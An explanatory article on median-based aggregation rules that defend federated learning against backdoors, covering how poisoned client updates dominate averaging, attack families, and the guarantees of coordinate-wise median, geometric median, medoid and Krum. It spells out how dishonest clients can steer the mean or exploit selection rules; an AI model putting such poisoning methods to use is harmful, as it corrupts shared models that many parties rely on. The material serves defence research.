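# Median-Based Model Selection Against Backdoors in Federated Learning

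## How a backdoor enters a federated model through averaging

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server, which combines them into a single model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed messages are useful training data but private. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that Google has used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for rating the credit of small businesses.

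Because federated learning keeps each client's data private, the server cannot check directly that a client trained honestly. A dishonest client can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an output of the attacker's choosing when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves normally. The backdoor usually enters the shared model when the server averages the clients' parameters.

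### One training round

At the start of round $t$, the server holds the global model, treated here as a long list of numbers $\theta^t$. It picks $K$ clients, often at random and often a small fraction of the total, and sends them $\theta^t$. Client $i$ starts from $\theta^t$ and trains for a few passes over its own data, producing a client model $\theta_i^t$. The difference $\Delta_i^t = \theta_i^t - \theta^t$ is the client update. The client can return either the model or the update, because the server has $\theta^t$ and can compute one from the other.

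The standard rule for combining the results is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the amount of data it held:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\theta_i^t$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples on client $i$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round. Many studies of backdoors drop the weights and take the plain mean:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i^t \;=\; \theta^t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i^t$$

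According to *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for federated backdoors (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the reason not to weight updates by dataset size is that a dishonest client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain more influence. Many implementations also multiply the average update by a server learning rate. A rate below one moves the global model only part of the way towards the mean.

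Averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small digit-recognising networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg works because it gives all clients a common start in every round. The common start also makes it meaningful to compare client models parameter by parameter, which any method based on a median of models relies on.

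### What a backdoor does

The standard example of a backdoor is the street-sign classifier trained in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It recognised signs normally but read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who hands the whole training job to a dishonest contractor. In federated learning, the attacker controls only one client or a few among many, but it controls them completely and can use them in two ways. In data poisoning, it adds triggered examples with false labels to the client's dataset and then trains exactly as the protocol prescribes. In model poisoning, it interferes with the training procedure or alters the parameters before the client returns them. *How To Backdoor Federated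 Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model poisoning as a separate class of attack and found it much stronger than data poisoning. Many later attacks combine the two.

### Main task accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a possibly backdoored model $f$. Main task accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that it classifies correctly:

$$\text{MTA} = \frac{\left|\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : f(x)=y\}\right|}{\left|D_{\text{test}}\right|}$$

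Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class $y^*$. Writing $x\oplus g$ for input $x$ with the trigger $g$ added:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\left|\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : y\neq y^*,\; f(x\oplus g)=y^*\}\right|}{\left|\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}} : y\neq y^*\}\right|}$$

The condition $y\neq y^*$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. Recent papers state it explicitly, including *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) and *SoK* (2026), a review of distributed backdoors by Lian, Zeng and Wang. Without this condition, a clean model would appear to have a backdoor. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a simple poisoning attack failed completely, but the measured backdoor accuracy was still 10% because the target was "bird" and a tenth of the images really were birds.

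Main task accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor because its formula includes no triggered inputs. Two models that agree on every clean test image get the same score, even if they classify images with the trigger sticker differently. An attacker who trains on both clean and triggered examples is aiming for that agreement. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts aircraft engine failures, where a backdoor reached 94.9% attack success while clean accuracy stayed statistically unchanged. A server operator cannot measure ASR instead because that requires knowing the trigger, which researchers know only because they planted the backdoor themselves.

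ASR needs care too, because a trigger optimised against the model may fool a network that nobody has poisoned. Dao and colleagues saw ASR of up to 60% for one such trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, before any poisoning began. Here a high ASR partly measures an ordinary weakness of image classifiers, and no rule for combining client models would bring it down to zero. ASR also depends on the averaging period. Dao and colleagues report the mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack, while *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* reports the mean over the last 100 rounds of training, so a backdoor that comes and goes will score differently under the two.

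### How one update can dominate the mean

For example, nine of ten clients might be honest and send updates of 0.01, −0.02, 0.03, 0.00, 0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.01 to a single parameter, which add up to 0.05. If the tenth client sends 0.05, the mean is 0.10/10 = 0.01, and that client has hardly any effect. If it sends 2.00 instead, the mean is 2.05/10 = 0.205, nearly seven times the largest honest update, while the median of the ten updates stays at 0.01.

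If the honest updates sum to $S$ and the one dishonest client sends $x$, the mean over all $K$ clients is $(S+x)/K$. Averaging divides $x$ by $K$ but does not limit how large $x$ can be. The same arithmetic applies to each of a neural network's millions of parameters.

Dividing by $K$ offers some protection against a poisoned update of ordinary size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancels most of its effect and that the global model soon loses the backdoor. An enlarged update still has its effect after averaging, and in their experiments it did not reduce main task accuracy.

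Dao and colleagues measured both cases under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, with a fixed trigger and a tenth of the clients controlled by the attacker. When these clients took part in a single round and enlarged their updates, ASR was 99.4%. When they sent updates of ordinary size whenever the server happened to pick them, over 300 rounds, ASR averaged 58.2% at the end of the attack and then stayed above 50% for another 263 rounds of clean training. Large updates plant a backdoor faster, but repeated updates of ordinary size can also work, so a defence that only limits the influence of large updates is incomplete.

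### What the server knows and what it can look for

Most work on defences assumes the same threat model. An honest server receives each client's parameters separately and unencrypted, but it never sees the clients' data and does not know which clients are dishonest. The dishonest clients may collude, and theorists often allow them to be Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, by fault or by design. They cannot tamper with honest clients or with the server's computation.

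Studies make different assumptions about the attacker and the server, and some of these favour the defender. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the server combines the models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's anomaly detector, which is the safer assumption in security work. Dao and colleagues also assume that the server has no clean validation data, whereas *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it has an auxiliary set of unlabelled examples. The attacker controls 10% of clients in Dao and colleagues' study, and 20%, 40% or 60% in Alharbi and colleagues'.

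The server cannot see individual models in every federated system. Some use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that median-based rules are incompatible with this protocol, because the server needs the individual models to compute a median.

Where it can see them, Alharbi and colleagues list three signatures that a poisoned update may carry:

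- An unusual direction. The angle between a poisoned update $a$ and an honest update $b$, which is $\cos^{-1}\!\left(\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}\right)$, is large, because the attacker is pulling the model towards a second task.
- An unusual size. The length $\|a\|$ is far greater than $\|b\|$, as in the calculation above.
- Only a subtle deviation. The attacker keeps $\|a-b\|$ below some small threshold $\epsilon$, so that neither direction nor size stands out.

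All of these definitions compare a poisoned update with an honest one, but the server is not told which updates are honest, so it needs a stand-in for $b$. The current global model is one candidate. The mean of the submitted models is a poor one because the attacker can shift it. A median of those models is the obvious alternative.

### When honest clients disagree

Honest updates differ because clients hold different data, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. Such data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed across clients) or heterogeneous. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits.

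Later studies mostly use an adjustable version. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. A parameter α sets how uneven the draws are, from the same mix of classes for every client when α is very large to a single class per client as α approaches zero. Very uneven data lowers accuracy even when every client is honest. In the most skewed settings, FedAvg reached 30.1% on CIFAR-10, against 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

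If all ten classes have the same Dirichlet parameter α, the chance that two images drawn from one client's distribution share a class is $(\alpha+1)/(10\alpha+1)$. The chance is 10% with perfectly even data, 19% at α = 0.9, 25% at α = 0.5 and 55% at α = 0.1. Alharbi and colleagues describe 0.7 and 0.9 as moderate heterogeneity and 0.5 or below as extreme. Results from different papers are hard to compare partly because the papers use different values of α. Dao and colleagues found 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the backdoor studies they compared. Papers also define α differently. Hsu and colleagues divide it among the classes, so their α = 0.5 gives each of ten classes a parameter of 0.05 and produces far more uneven clients than α = 0.5 in the formula above.

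Heterogeneity in clients' data produces the same signatures as an attack, which makes attacks harder to detect. An honest client whose photos are nearly all of trucks will return an update with an unusual direction and perhaps an unusual size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server has to accept such models, since learning from unusual data is a large part of the reason for federating. As the spread of honest updates widens, a poisoned update becomes harder to distinguish from them.

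### The main families of attack

Five kinds of attack recur in tests of median-based defences. The short names in brackets are those of well-known examples.

- Fixed trigger: every dishonest client trains on the same unchanging pattern, such as a small square in the corner of an image.
- Distributed trigger (DBA): each dishonest client trains on one piece of the pattern, and the attacker uses the assembled whole later.
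- Adaptive trigger (A3FL): the attacker keeps adjusting the pattern to the global model as training goes on.
- Parameter flipping (F3BA): the attacker reverses the sign of a small set of parameters in its client model.
- Scaling (TSBA): the attacker multiplies its update by a factor, to gain influence or to keep the size within a range that looks normal.

The distributed trigger may not deserve its reputation for being more successful and stealthier than a single trigger. Xie and colleagues reported both advantages when they introduced it in *DBA* (2020), and surveys such as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) repeated the finding. Dao and colleagues found instead that when the server picked clients at random, the distributed trigger did considerably worse than a fixed one with the same number of trigger pixels.

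Lian and colleagues offer an explanation for the original result. The early comparisons set several attackers with a split trigger against one attacker with the whole trigger, so both the number of attackers and the form of the trigger changed. In 875 paired training runs, adding attackers raised ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, with equal tuning, changed ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points, with gains when the pieces were far apart in the corners of the image. Models trained on split triggers also responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of the full-trigger rate, so testing a defence only against the assembled pattern may miss several smaller triggers that also work.

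## Three ways to take the median of a set of client models

A list of numbers has one median, the middle value when the list is sorted. A client model is a vector of millions of numbers, and vectors have no natural order. There are several ways to extend the median to vectors, and they can give different results for the same set of clients.

The three ways differ because the median of a list of numbers is both the middle value and the number with the smallest total distance to all the values, but for vectors these two definitions can give different results. For the list 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0, the median is 1.1, and its distances to the five values add up to 8.4. For the mean, 2.62, they add up to 12.76. The mean instead minimises the total of the squared distances, and squaring gives the remote value, 9.0, much more influence.

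Suppose five clients each train a model with two parameters. Clients A, B, C and D are honest and send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.1, 2.1). Client E is poisoned and sends (9.0, −6.0). The mean of all five is (2.62, 0.42), which is far from every honest model. If the server knew E was dishonest, it would average the other four and get (1.025, 2.025).

### Coordinate-wise median

The simplest extension takes the ordinary median of each parameter separately. With $K$ clients, and $\theta_{i,j}$ for the value of parameter $j$ in client $i$'s model, entry $j$ of the coordinate-wise median is:

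$$m_j = \operatorname{median}(\theta_{1,j},\,\theta_{2,j},\,\dots,\,\theta_{K,j})$$

In the example, the middle values of the first and second parameters are 1.1 and 2.0, so the coordinate-wise median is (1.1, 2.0). This model takes its first entry from D and its second from A, and no client sent it.

With an even number of clients, the median is the average of the two middle values. Mitra and colleagues worked with four clients and point out that the median then equals a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With more clients, the two rules can differ. For A to E, the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is (1.1, 1.97).

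*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) both proposed the coordinate-wise median for distributed training. Xie and colleagues call it the marginal median. Both groups applied it to the gradients that each worker computes from its data at every training step. Yin and colleagues also applied it to whole models, in a version with a single round of communication where each worker first trains a model on its own data. The formula is the same for gradients and models. Taking the median of client updates is also equivalent to taking the median of client models, because every update subtracts the same global model $\theta^t$.

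### Geometric median

The geometric median keeps the other property of the ordinary median, the smallest total distance:

$$m = \arg\min_{z \in \mathbb{R}^d} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert z - \theta_i \rVert$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $z$ may be any point, whether or not a client sent it. The distances are not squared; if they were, the formula would give the mean.

Finding this point is an old problem in geometry, the Fermat–Weber problem, and *PROBI* (2013) notes that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves it in general. The usual approximation is Weiszfeld's algorithm. At the minimum, the unit vectors pointing from $z$ to the client models cancel out, unless $z$ falls exactly on one of those models. *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem and Weiszfeld's Algorithm in the Light of Convex Analysis* (2013) rearranges that condition into a weighted average of the client models,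 in which each weight is one divided by the client's distance from $z$. The weights depend on the unknown $z$, so the server starts from a guess and repeats the calculation:

$$z^{(s+1)} = \frac{\sum_{i} \theta_i \,/\, \lVert z^{(s)} - \theta_i \rVert}{\sum_{i} 1 \,/\, \lVert z^{(s)} - \theta_i \rVert}$$

In the example, the iteration starts from the mean, where every client has a weight of 20%. E lies 9.05 from the mean, and the honest clients lie between 2.0 and 2.5 from it. After one step, E's weight is 5.8% and the estimate is (1.50, 1.54). After two steps, E's weight is 1.4% and the estimate is (1.18, 1.86). The iteration settles at about (1.047, 2.000), where E has a weight of 0.2% and A, the nearest client, has 57%.

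The division is undefined if an estimate lands exactly on a client model. This is rare. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, cites a proof by Kuhn that the iteration converges from all but countably many starting points. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, avoid the problem by treating any distance below a tiny threshold as equal to the threshold. They found that three to five iterations gave a good approximation.

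*Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) had already used the geometric median to combine estimates from several machines. Pillutla and colleagues applied it to client models in federated learning, under the name RFA, and made it compatible with secure aggregation. Their method is an exception to Bagdasaryan and colleagues' point that a server needs the individual models to compute a median. In each iteration, the server broadcasts its current estimate, every client computes its own weight, and the server receives only the weighted sums. Three iterations require three times as much communication as federated averaging. Clients must report their weights honestly, so this version does not protect against an attacker who fully controls a client.

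### Medoid

The medoid minimises the same total distance, but only over the models that clients sent:

$$m = \arg\min_{z \in \{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K\}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert z - \theta_i \rVert$$

In the example, the totals are 12.02 for A, 12.09 for D, 12.20 for B, 12.76 for C and 45.26 for E, so A is the medoid. Each honest client's total is mostly its distance to E, which is about 11 for all four, so the much smaller distances among the honest clients help decide which one is the medoid.

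Papers do not always distinguish the medoid from the geometric median. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) uses the name "GeoMed" for a rule that picks the submitted update with the smallest total of squared distances, and *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) also describes a geometric median that selects one of the updates. Squaring the distances changes the result in the example. The squared totals are 122.18 for B, 128.18 for A, 128.24 for D and 134.98 for C, so GeoMed returns B, the honest model nearest to the attacker.

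It does so because the submitted model with the smallest squared total is always the one nearest the mean, and an attacker can move the mean. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows how two dishonest clients can exploit this. One sends an extreme vector that drags the mean away, and the other sends the resulting mean. If a sixth client F joined the example and sent (2.62, 0.42), its squared total would be 102.6 and the best honest total would be B's 126.1, so the server would adopt F's model. With plain distances, the server would adopt B's model, whose total would be 14.2 against 18.1 for F's. Readers comparing "GeoMed" results across papers should therefore check which formula each paper used. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far the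 medoid can be from the honest models.

### Krum and mean around median

Two further rules build on these ideas and appear in most comparisons. Both require the server to assume a number $f$ of dishonest clients.

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to remove the influence of very remote vectors. They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server scores each client model by its squared distances to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours only, and keeps the model with the lowest score:

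$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of those neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues require $K > 2f+2$, so five clients allow for one attacker. With $f=1$, each score in the example uses the model's two nearest neighbours. The scores are 0.10 for A, 0.12 for D, 0.18 for B and C, and 249.68 for E, so Krum returns A. E's position no longer affects the honest clients' scores, because E is never among their two nearest neighbours.

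Krum returns a single model. To avoid "wasting the contribution" of the other clients, Blanchard and colleagues also proposed a version that repeats the selection $m$ times, removing the winner each time, and averages the $m$ selected models. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the name MultiKrum for a version that computes the scores once and averages the $m$ best models. They list more than ten papers that suggest practitioners prefer MultiKrum to Krum. In the example, $m=2$ averages A and D to give (1.05, 2.05), and $m=4$ recovers the honest mean exactly.

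Mean around median, from Xie and colleagues, takes the coordinate-wise median and then, for each parameter, averages the $K-f$ values nearest to it, including the median itself. With $f=1$, the server discards 9.0 from the first parameter and −6.0 from the second, which again gives the honest mean, (1.025, 2.025). Unlike MultiKrum, this method can discard different clients for different parameters. It also depends on a reasonable guess for $f$. With $f=0$ it is the plain mean, and in one of Xie and colleagues' tests, where the attacker corrupted randomly chosen values, training collapsed when they set $f$ too low.

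The table compares the rules on the example and gives the order of the server's computing time for $K$ clients and $d$ parameters. $I$ is the number of Weiszfeld iterations.

| Rule | Result | Distance from honest mean | Computing time | Needs $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (2.62, 0.42) | 2.26 | $Kd$ | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.1, 2.0) | 0.08 | $Kd$ on average | No |
| Geometric median | (1.05, 2.00) | 0.03 | $IKd$ | No |
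| Medoid | (1.0, 2.0), model A | 0.04 | $K^2d$ | No |
| Krum | (1.0, 2.0), model A | 0.04 | $K^2(d+\log K)$ | Yes |
| Mean around median | (1.025, 2.025) | 0 | $Kd$ on average | Yes |

The order of the distances is specific to these numbers, and E is so far from the other models that any sensible rule can handle it. The computing times apply more generally. The coordinate-wise median takes as long to compute as the mean, up to a constant factor, if the server uses a selection algorithm that finds the middle value without a full sort. The entry for the geometric median follows *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026). *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm with a better guarantee, but Pillutla and colleagues doubt that it is practical. The medoid and Krum need the distance between every pair of clients, or 4,950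 distances for 100 clients, while three Weiszfeld iterations need 300.

Measured running times can contradict the operation counts. *SpectralKrum* (2025) timed the rules on the same hardware and found that Krum and its relatives added modest overhead, while the coordinate-wise and geometric medians were both significantly slower. A likely reason is that computers calculate distances between a few dozen vectors very efficiently, while finding the middle value separately for millions of parameters is slower than the operation count suggests. For a small group of clients, then, the quadratic running time of Krum and the medoid is a weak argument against them.

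### New vectors and submitted models

These rules differ mainly in what they return. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and mean around median construct a new vector, which usually matches no client's model. The medoid and Krum select a model that a client sent. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a software benchmark of attacks and defences, describes Krum as keeping one client's model as the global model, and RFA as computing a new one in place of the average. MultiKrum combines the two approaches. It returns a new vector, but includes each client model either whole or not at all.

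Selecting a single client's model has the advantage that its parameters fit each other, because training adjusted them together so that each layer fits the output of the one before. The coordinate-wise median may take neighbouring parameters from different clients, and its formula does not ensure that they work together. It still often produces a working network, probably because the clients start training from the same model, which also makes averaging work.

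The coordinate-wise median can also lose what every client has learned. If three clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each has changed a different parameter, but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the global model does not change. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) notes that the geometric median is always a weighted average of the inputs. The coordinate-wise median in this example is not. All three updates tie for the medoid, so the server keeps one and loses the other two.

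That loss is the main drawback of selecting a single model. The server discards the training of $K-1$ clients in every round, and the new global model has all the peculiarities of the selected one. If the selected client's photos are nearly all of trucks, that round's global model was trained mostly on trucks. A constructed vector can draw on every client, although some have little influence. In the example, the geometric median gives A more than half the weight.

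Selection also makes a mistake more serious. If the server selects a poisoned model, that model becomes the global model, with no averaging to dilute the backdoor. An attacker can cause this by staying close to the honest clients. If E sent (1.05, 2.05) instead of (9.0, −6.0), the medoid and Krum would both return E's model. Constructing a vector would not help here, because the coordinate-wise and geometric medians would also equal (1.05, 2.05). All four rules depend on where the models lie relative to one another, and E's model would now be the most central.

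Constructing each parameter separately helps when corruption is spread across clients. Xie and colleagues considered faults that alter one parameter in every client's vector, with a different parameter altered for each client. Any rule that selects a single client's vector will then return a corrupted one, but each parameter has only one bad value, and the coordinate-wise median is robust to it. This matters more for transmission errors than for backdoors, where the attacker usually controls a few clients completely.

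### The rules compared without an attack

Xie and colleagues measured how these rules affect accuracy in an early experiment with 20 workers, all honest. They trained a small network for 500 rounds to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. In each round, every worker sent a gradient computed from 32 images. The researchers repeated each run ten times and compared test accuracy throughout training.

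The geometric median, the mean around median and a multiple-selection version of Krum performed like plain averaging. The coordinate-wise median converged slightly more slowly, and the medoid and Krum were the slowest. The gaps were tiny and narrowed when each worker used more images per gradient. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

The effect of batch size suggests that the medoid and Krum lagged because they select a single worker's gradient, which is a noisy estimate when computed from 32 images. Averaging 20 such gradients uses 640 images and cancels much of the noise. With more images per worker, each gradient is less noisy, so averaging helps less.

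*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) later reported a similar test, also on MNIST with 20 honest workers. When all workers drew their data from the same distribution, test accuracy was 98.8% with averaging, 98.6% with the geometric median, 98.0% with Krum and 97.7% with the coordinate-wise median. The coordinate-wise median did slightly worse than Krum here, so constructing a vector does not always give higher accuracy than selecting one.

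The conditions in both experiments favor selection, because the workers have similar data and send similar gradients, so any one gradient is a fair substitute for the rest. Even then, choosing a single worker's gradient somewhat reduced speed or accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' test, choosing several and averaging them removed the loss. These results are a good reason to keep more than one model when a server selects whole client models.

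## What the median guarantees that the mean does not

If most clients are honest, every entry of the coordinate-wise median lies between the smallest and largest values that honest clients sent for that parameter, whatever the dishonest clients send. A single dishonest client can move the mean outside this range.

### The range proof

Suppose that $q$ of the $K$ clients are dishonest, with $q < K/2$, and consider any one parameter. If $K$ is odd, at least $(K+1)/2$ of the clients' values are greater than or equal to the median. At most $(K-1)/2$ clients are dishonest, so at least one of these values is honest. Similarly, at least one honest value is less than or equal to the median, so the median lies between two honest values. If $K$ is even, the same argument applies to each of the two middle values, and therefore to their average. Xie and colleagues prove the result by this kind of counting.

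The proof makes no assumption about the clients' data, so it also holds when the data is heterogeneous, though the honest range is then wider. The guarantee is strongest when honest clients agree. If they all send the same value, the median equals that value.

To move the mean to any target $T$, one client only needs to know the sum $S$ of the honest values and send

$$x = KT - S$$

In the earlier example, nine honest updates sum to 0.05. A tenth client can make the mean 5 by sending 49.95. By doing the same for every parameter, it can set the whole global model.

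The nine honest updates ranged from −0.02 to 0.03. An enormous positive number from the tenth client leaves the median at 0.01, as before, and an enormous negative one lowers it only to 0.005. Eight dishonest clients acting together could push the median to either end of the honest range but no further. With nine, half of the 18 values would be dishonest, so the dishonest clients could control one of the two middle values and move the median as far as they liked.

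### Breakdown points

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. With $K$ clients, it is $1/K$ for the mean, which approaches zero as $K$ grows, and one half for the coordinate-wise median. No sensible rule can do better than one half, because when half the inputs are corrupted, there is no way to tell from the values which half is honest. The trimmed mean breaks down once the dishonest clients outnumber the values it drops at each end.

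A breakdown point gives only the share of corruption at which protection fails completely. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, recommend a more detailed measure called the maximum bias, which is the largest shift that a given share of corruption can cause. They credit a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber with showing that, for a single parameter, the median has the smallest maximum bias of all equivariant estimators of location, meaning those that shift by the same amount as the data when all the data shifts together.

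The result does not carry over directly to vectors. Tukey's median, which picks the point most deeply surrounded by data in every direction, has a breakdown point of one third, according to Adrover and Ruiz. The coordinate-wise median keeps its breakdown point of one half, but it guarantees only that each parameter stays within the range of the honest models' values. Together these ranges form a box, and a corner of that box can be far from every honest model.

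Cambus and colleagues measured how far. They drew the smallest ball that contains all the honest models and proved that a point in the box can lie up to $\sqrt{d}$ times the ball's radius from its centre, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that allows 1,000 radii. Their limits for the geometric median and the medoid do not depend on $d$. With $t$ dishonest clients out of $K$, the limits are

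$$\frac{2(K-t)}{K-2t} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3K-2t}{K-2t}$$

radii respectively. With 20% of clients dishonest, this gives 2.7 radii for the geometric median and 4.3 for the medoid. With 40%, it gives 6 and 11. Both limits stay finite until half the clients are dishonest, so a server that selects one whole model by its total distance to the others also has some protection.

Selecting models before taking the median can weaken the guarantee. *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule that keeps the $K-t$ models lying closest together and then takes their coordinate-wise median. It proves that the result stays in the box if fewer than a third of the clients are dishonest. The limit drops from a half to a third because the server may discard $t$ honest models and keep all $t$ dishonest ones. The remaining $K-2t$ honest models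 must then outnumber the dishonest ones, which requires $K-2t > t$.

### Error rates with many clients

A median inside the honest range may still be far from the right answer if the range is wide. Yin and colleagues worked out the remaining error for $m$ clients with $n$ training examples each, when a share $\alpha$ of the clients is dishonest. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter.) In every step, each client sends the gradient computed from all its data, and the server takes a coordinate-wise median or a trimmed mean. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the final model's distance from the best possible one is:

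$$\text{median:}\quad \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{trimmed mean:}\quad \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

- $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is ordinary sampling error. Any method that learns from $nm$ examples has it, with or without attackers.
- $\alpha/\sqrt n$ is the effect of the dishonest clients. A gradient computed from $n$ examples is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, so honest gradients scatter by that amount. Dishonest clients can hide in the scatter and pull the median by a fraction of it that is roughly proportional to their share.
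- $1/n$ comes from skewness. The server wants the mean of the honest gradients, but the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. Averaging over $n$ examples makes each client's gradient nearly symmetric, though not completely.

An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 illustrates the skewness error. If each client sends the average of 100 draws, the median of those averages is about 0.9967 instead of 1, even with a million honest clients. Yin and colleagues ignore this error when each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients. A few hospitals with large archives would meet that condition, but a million phones with a hundred photos each would not.

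Recruiting more clients reduces only the ordinary sampling error, $1/\sqrt{nm}$. Ignoring constants, the damage from dishonest clients exceeds this error once $\alpha$ is above $1/\sqrt m$, which is 10% for 100 clients and 1% for 10,000. Beyond that point, extra clients help little if the same share of them is dishonest. Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve an error below $\alpha/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt{nm}$, so this limit is not specific to the median. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) describes the same limit in the simpler problem of estimating a mean, where the smallest achievable bias for normal data is proportional to the corrupted share, however large the sample.

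Yin and colleagues also ran a test under nearly ideal conditions, with the MNIST digits divided at random among 40 clients. Two of the clients replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$. With plain averaging, this attack lowered a simple classifier's test accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. The coordinate-wise median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%. The two clients sent gradients of moderate size, so the median can help even when malicious gradients are not extreme. But the attack was crude and had no hidden trigger.

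### The assumptions behind the rates

The most important assumption is that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. The scatter between their gradients shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ only if this holds. If one client photographs trucks and another photographs cats, their gradients differ even when each has a million photos, and dishonest clients can hide in that permanent difference. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) derives an error floor of $4\kappa\zeta$ for a related training method, where $\zeta$ measures how much honest clients' true gradients differ and $\kappa$ depends on the aggregation rule. More training rounds do not lower the floor, which disappears only when $\zeta$ is zero.

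The median has milder requirements than the trimmed mean in other respects. Yin and colleagues assume that the gradients have limited variance and skewness for the median, but need the stronger assumption of thin (sub-exponential) tails for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean also requires an upper limit on the share of dishonest clients, which the server uses to decide how many values to drop.

The bound on distance from the best model applies to strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. This condition is hard to meet with neural networks. For their uneven losses, Yin and colleagues proved only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. Such a point may be a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions but not in others. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that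 dishonest clients can exploit saddles by creating fake minima near them, even when the server combines the gradients robustly.

The other condition concerns the number of clients. The theorem for the median requires

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+nm\hat L D)}{m(1-\alpha)}} + \frac{0.4748\,S}{\sqrt n} < \frac12$$

where $S$ now stands for the limit on skewness, $\hat L$ for the smoothness of the loss and $D$ for the size of the parameter space. The square root alone must be below one half, so in practice $m$ must be more than four times $d$. A network with a million parameters would need over four million clients. The rates are therefore a guide to how the error behaves, not a guarantee for the networks in backdoor studies. The range proof needs no such condition.

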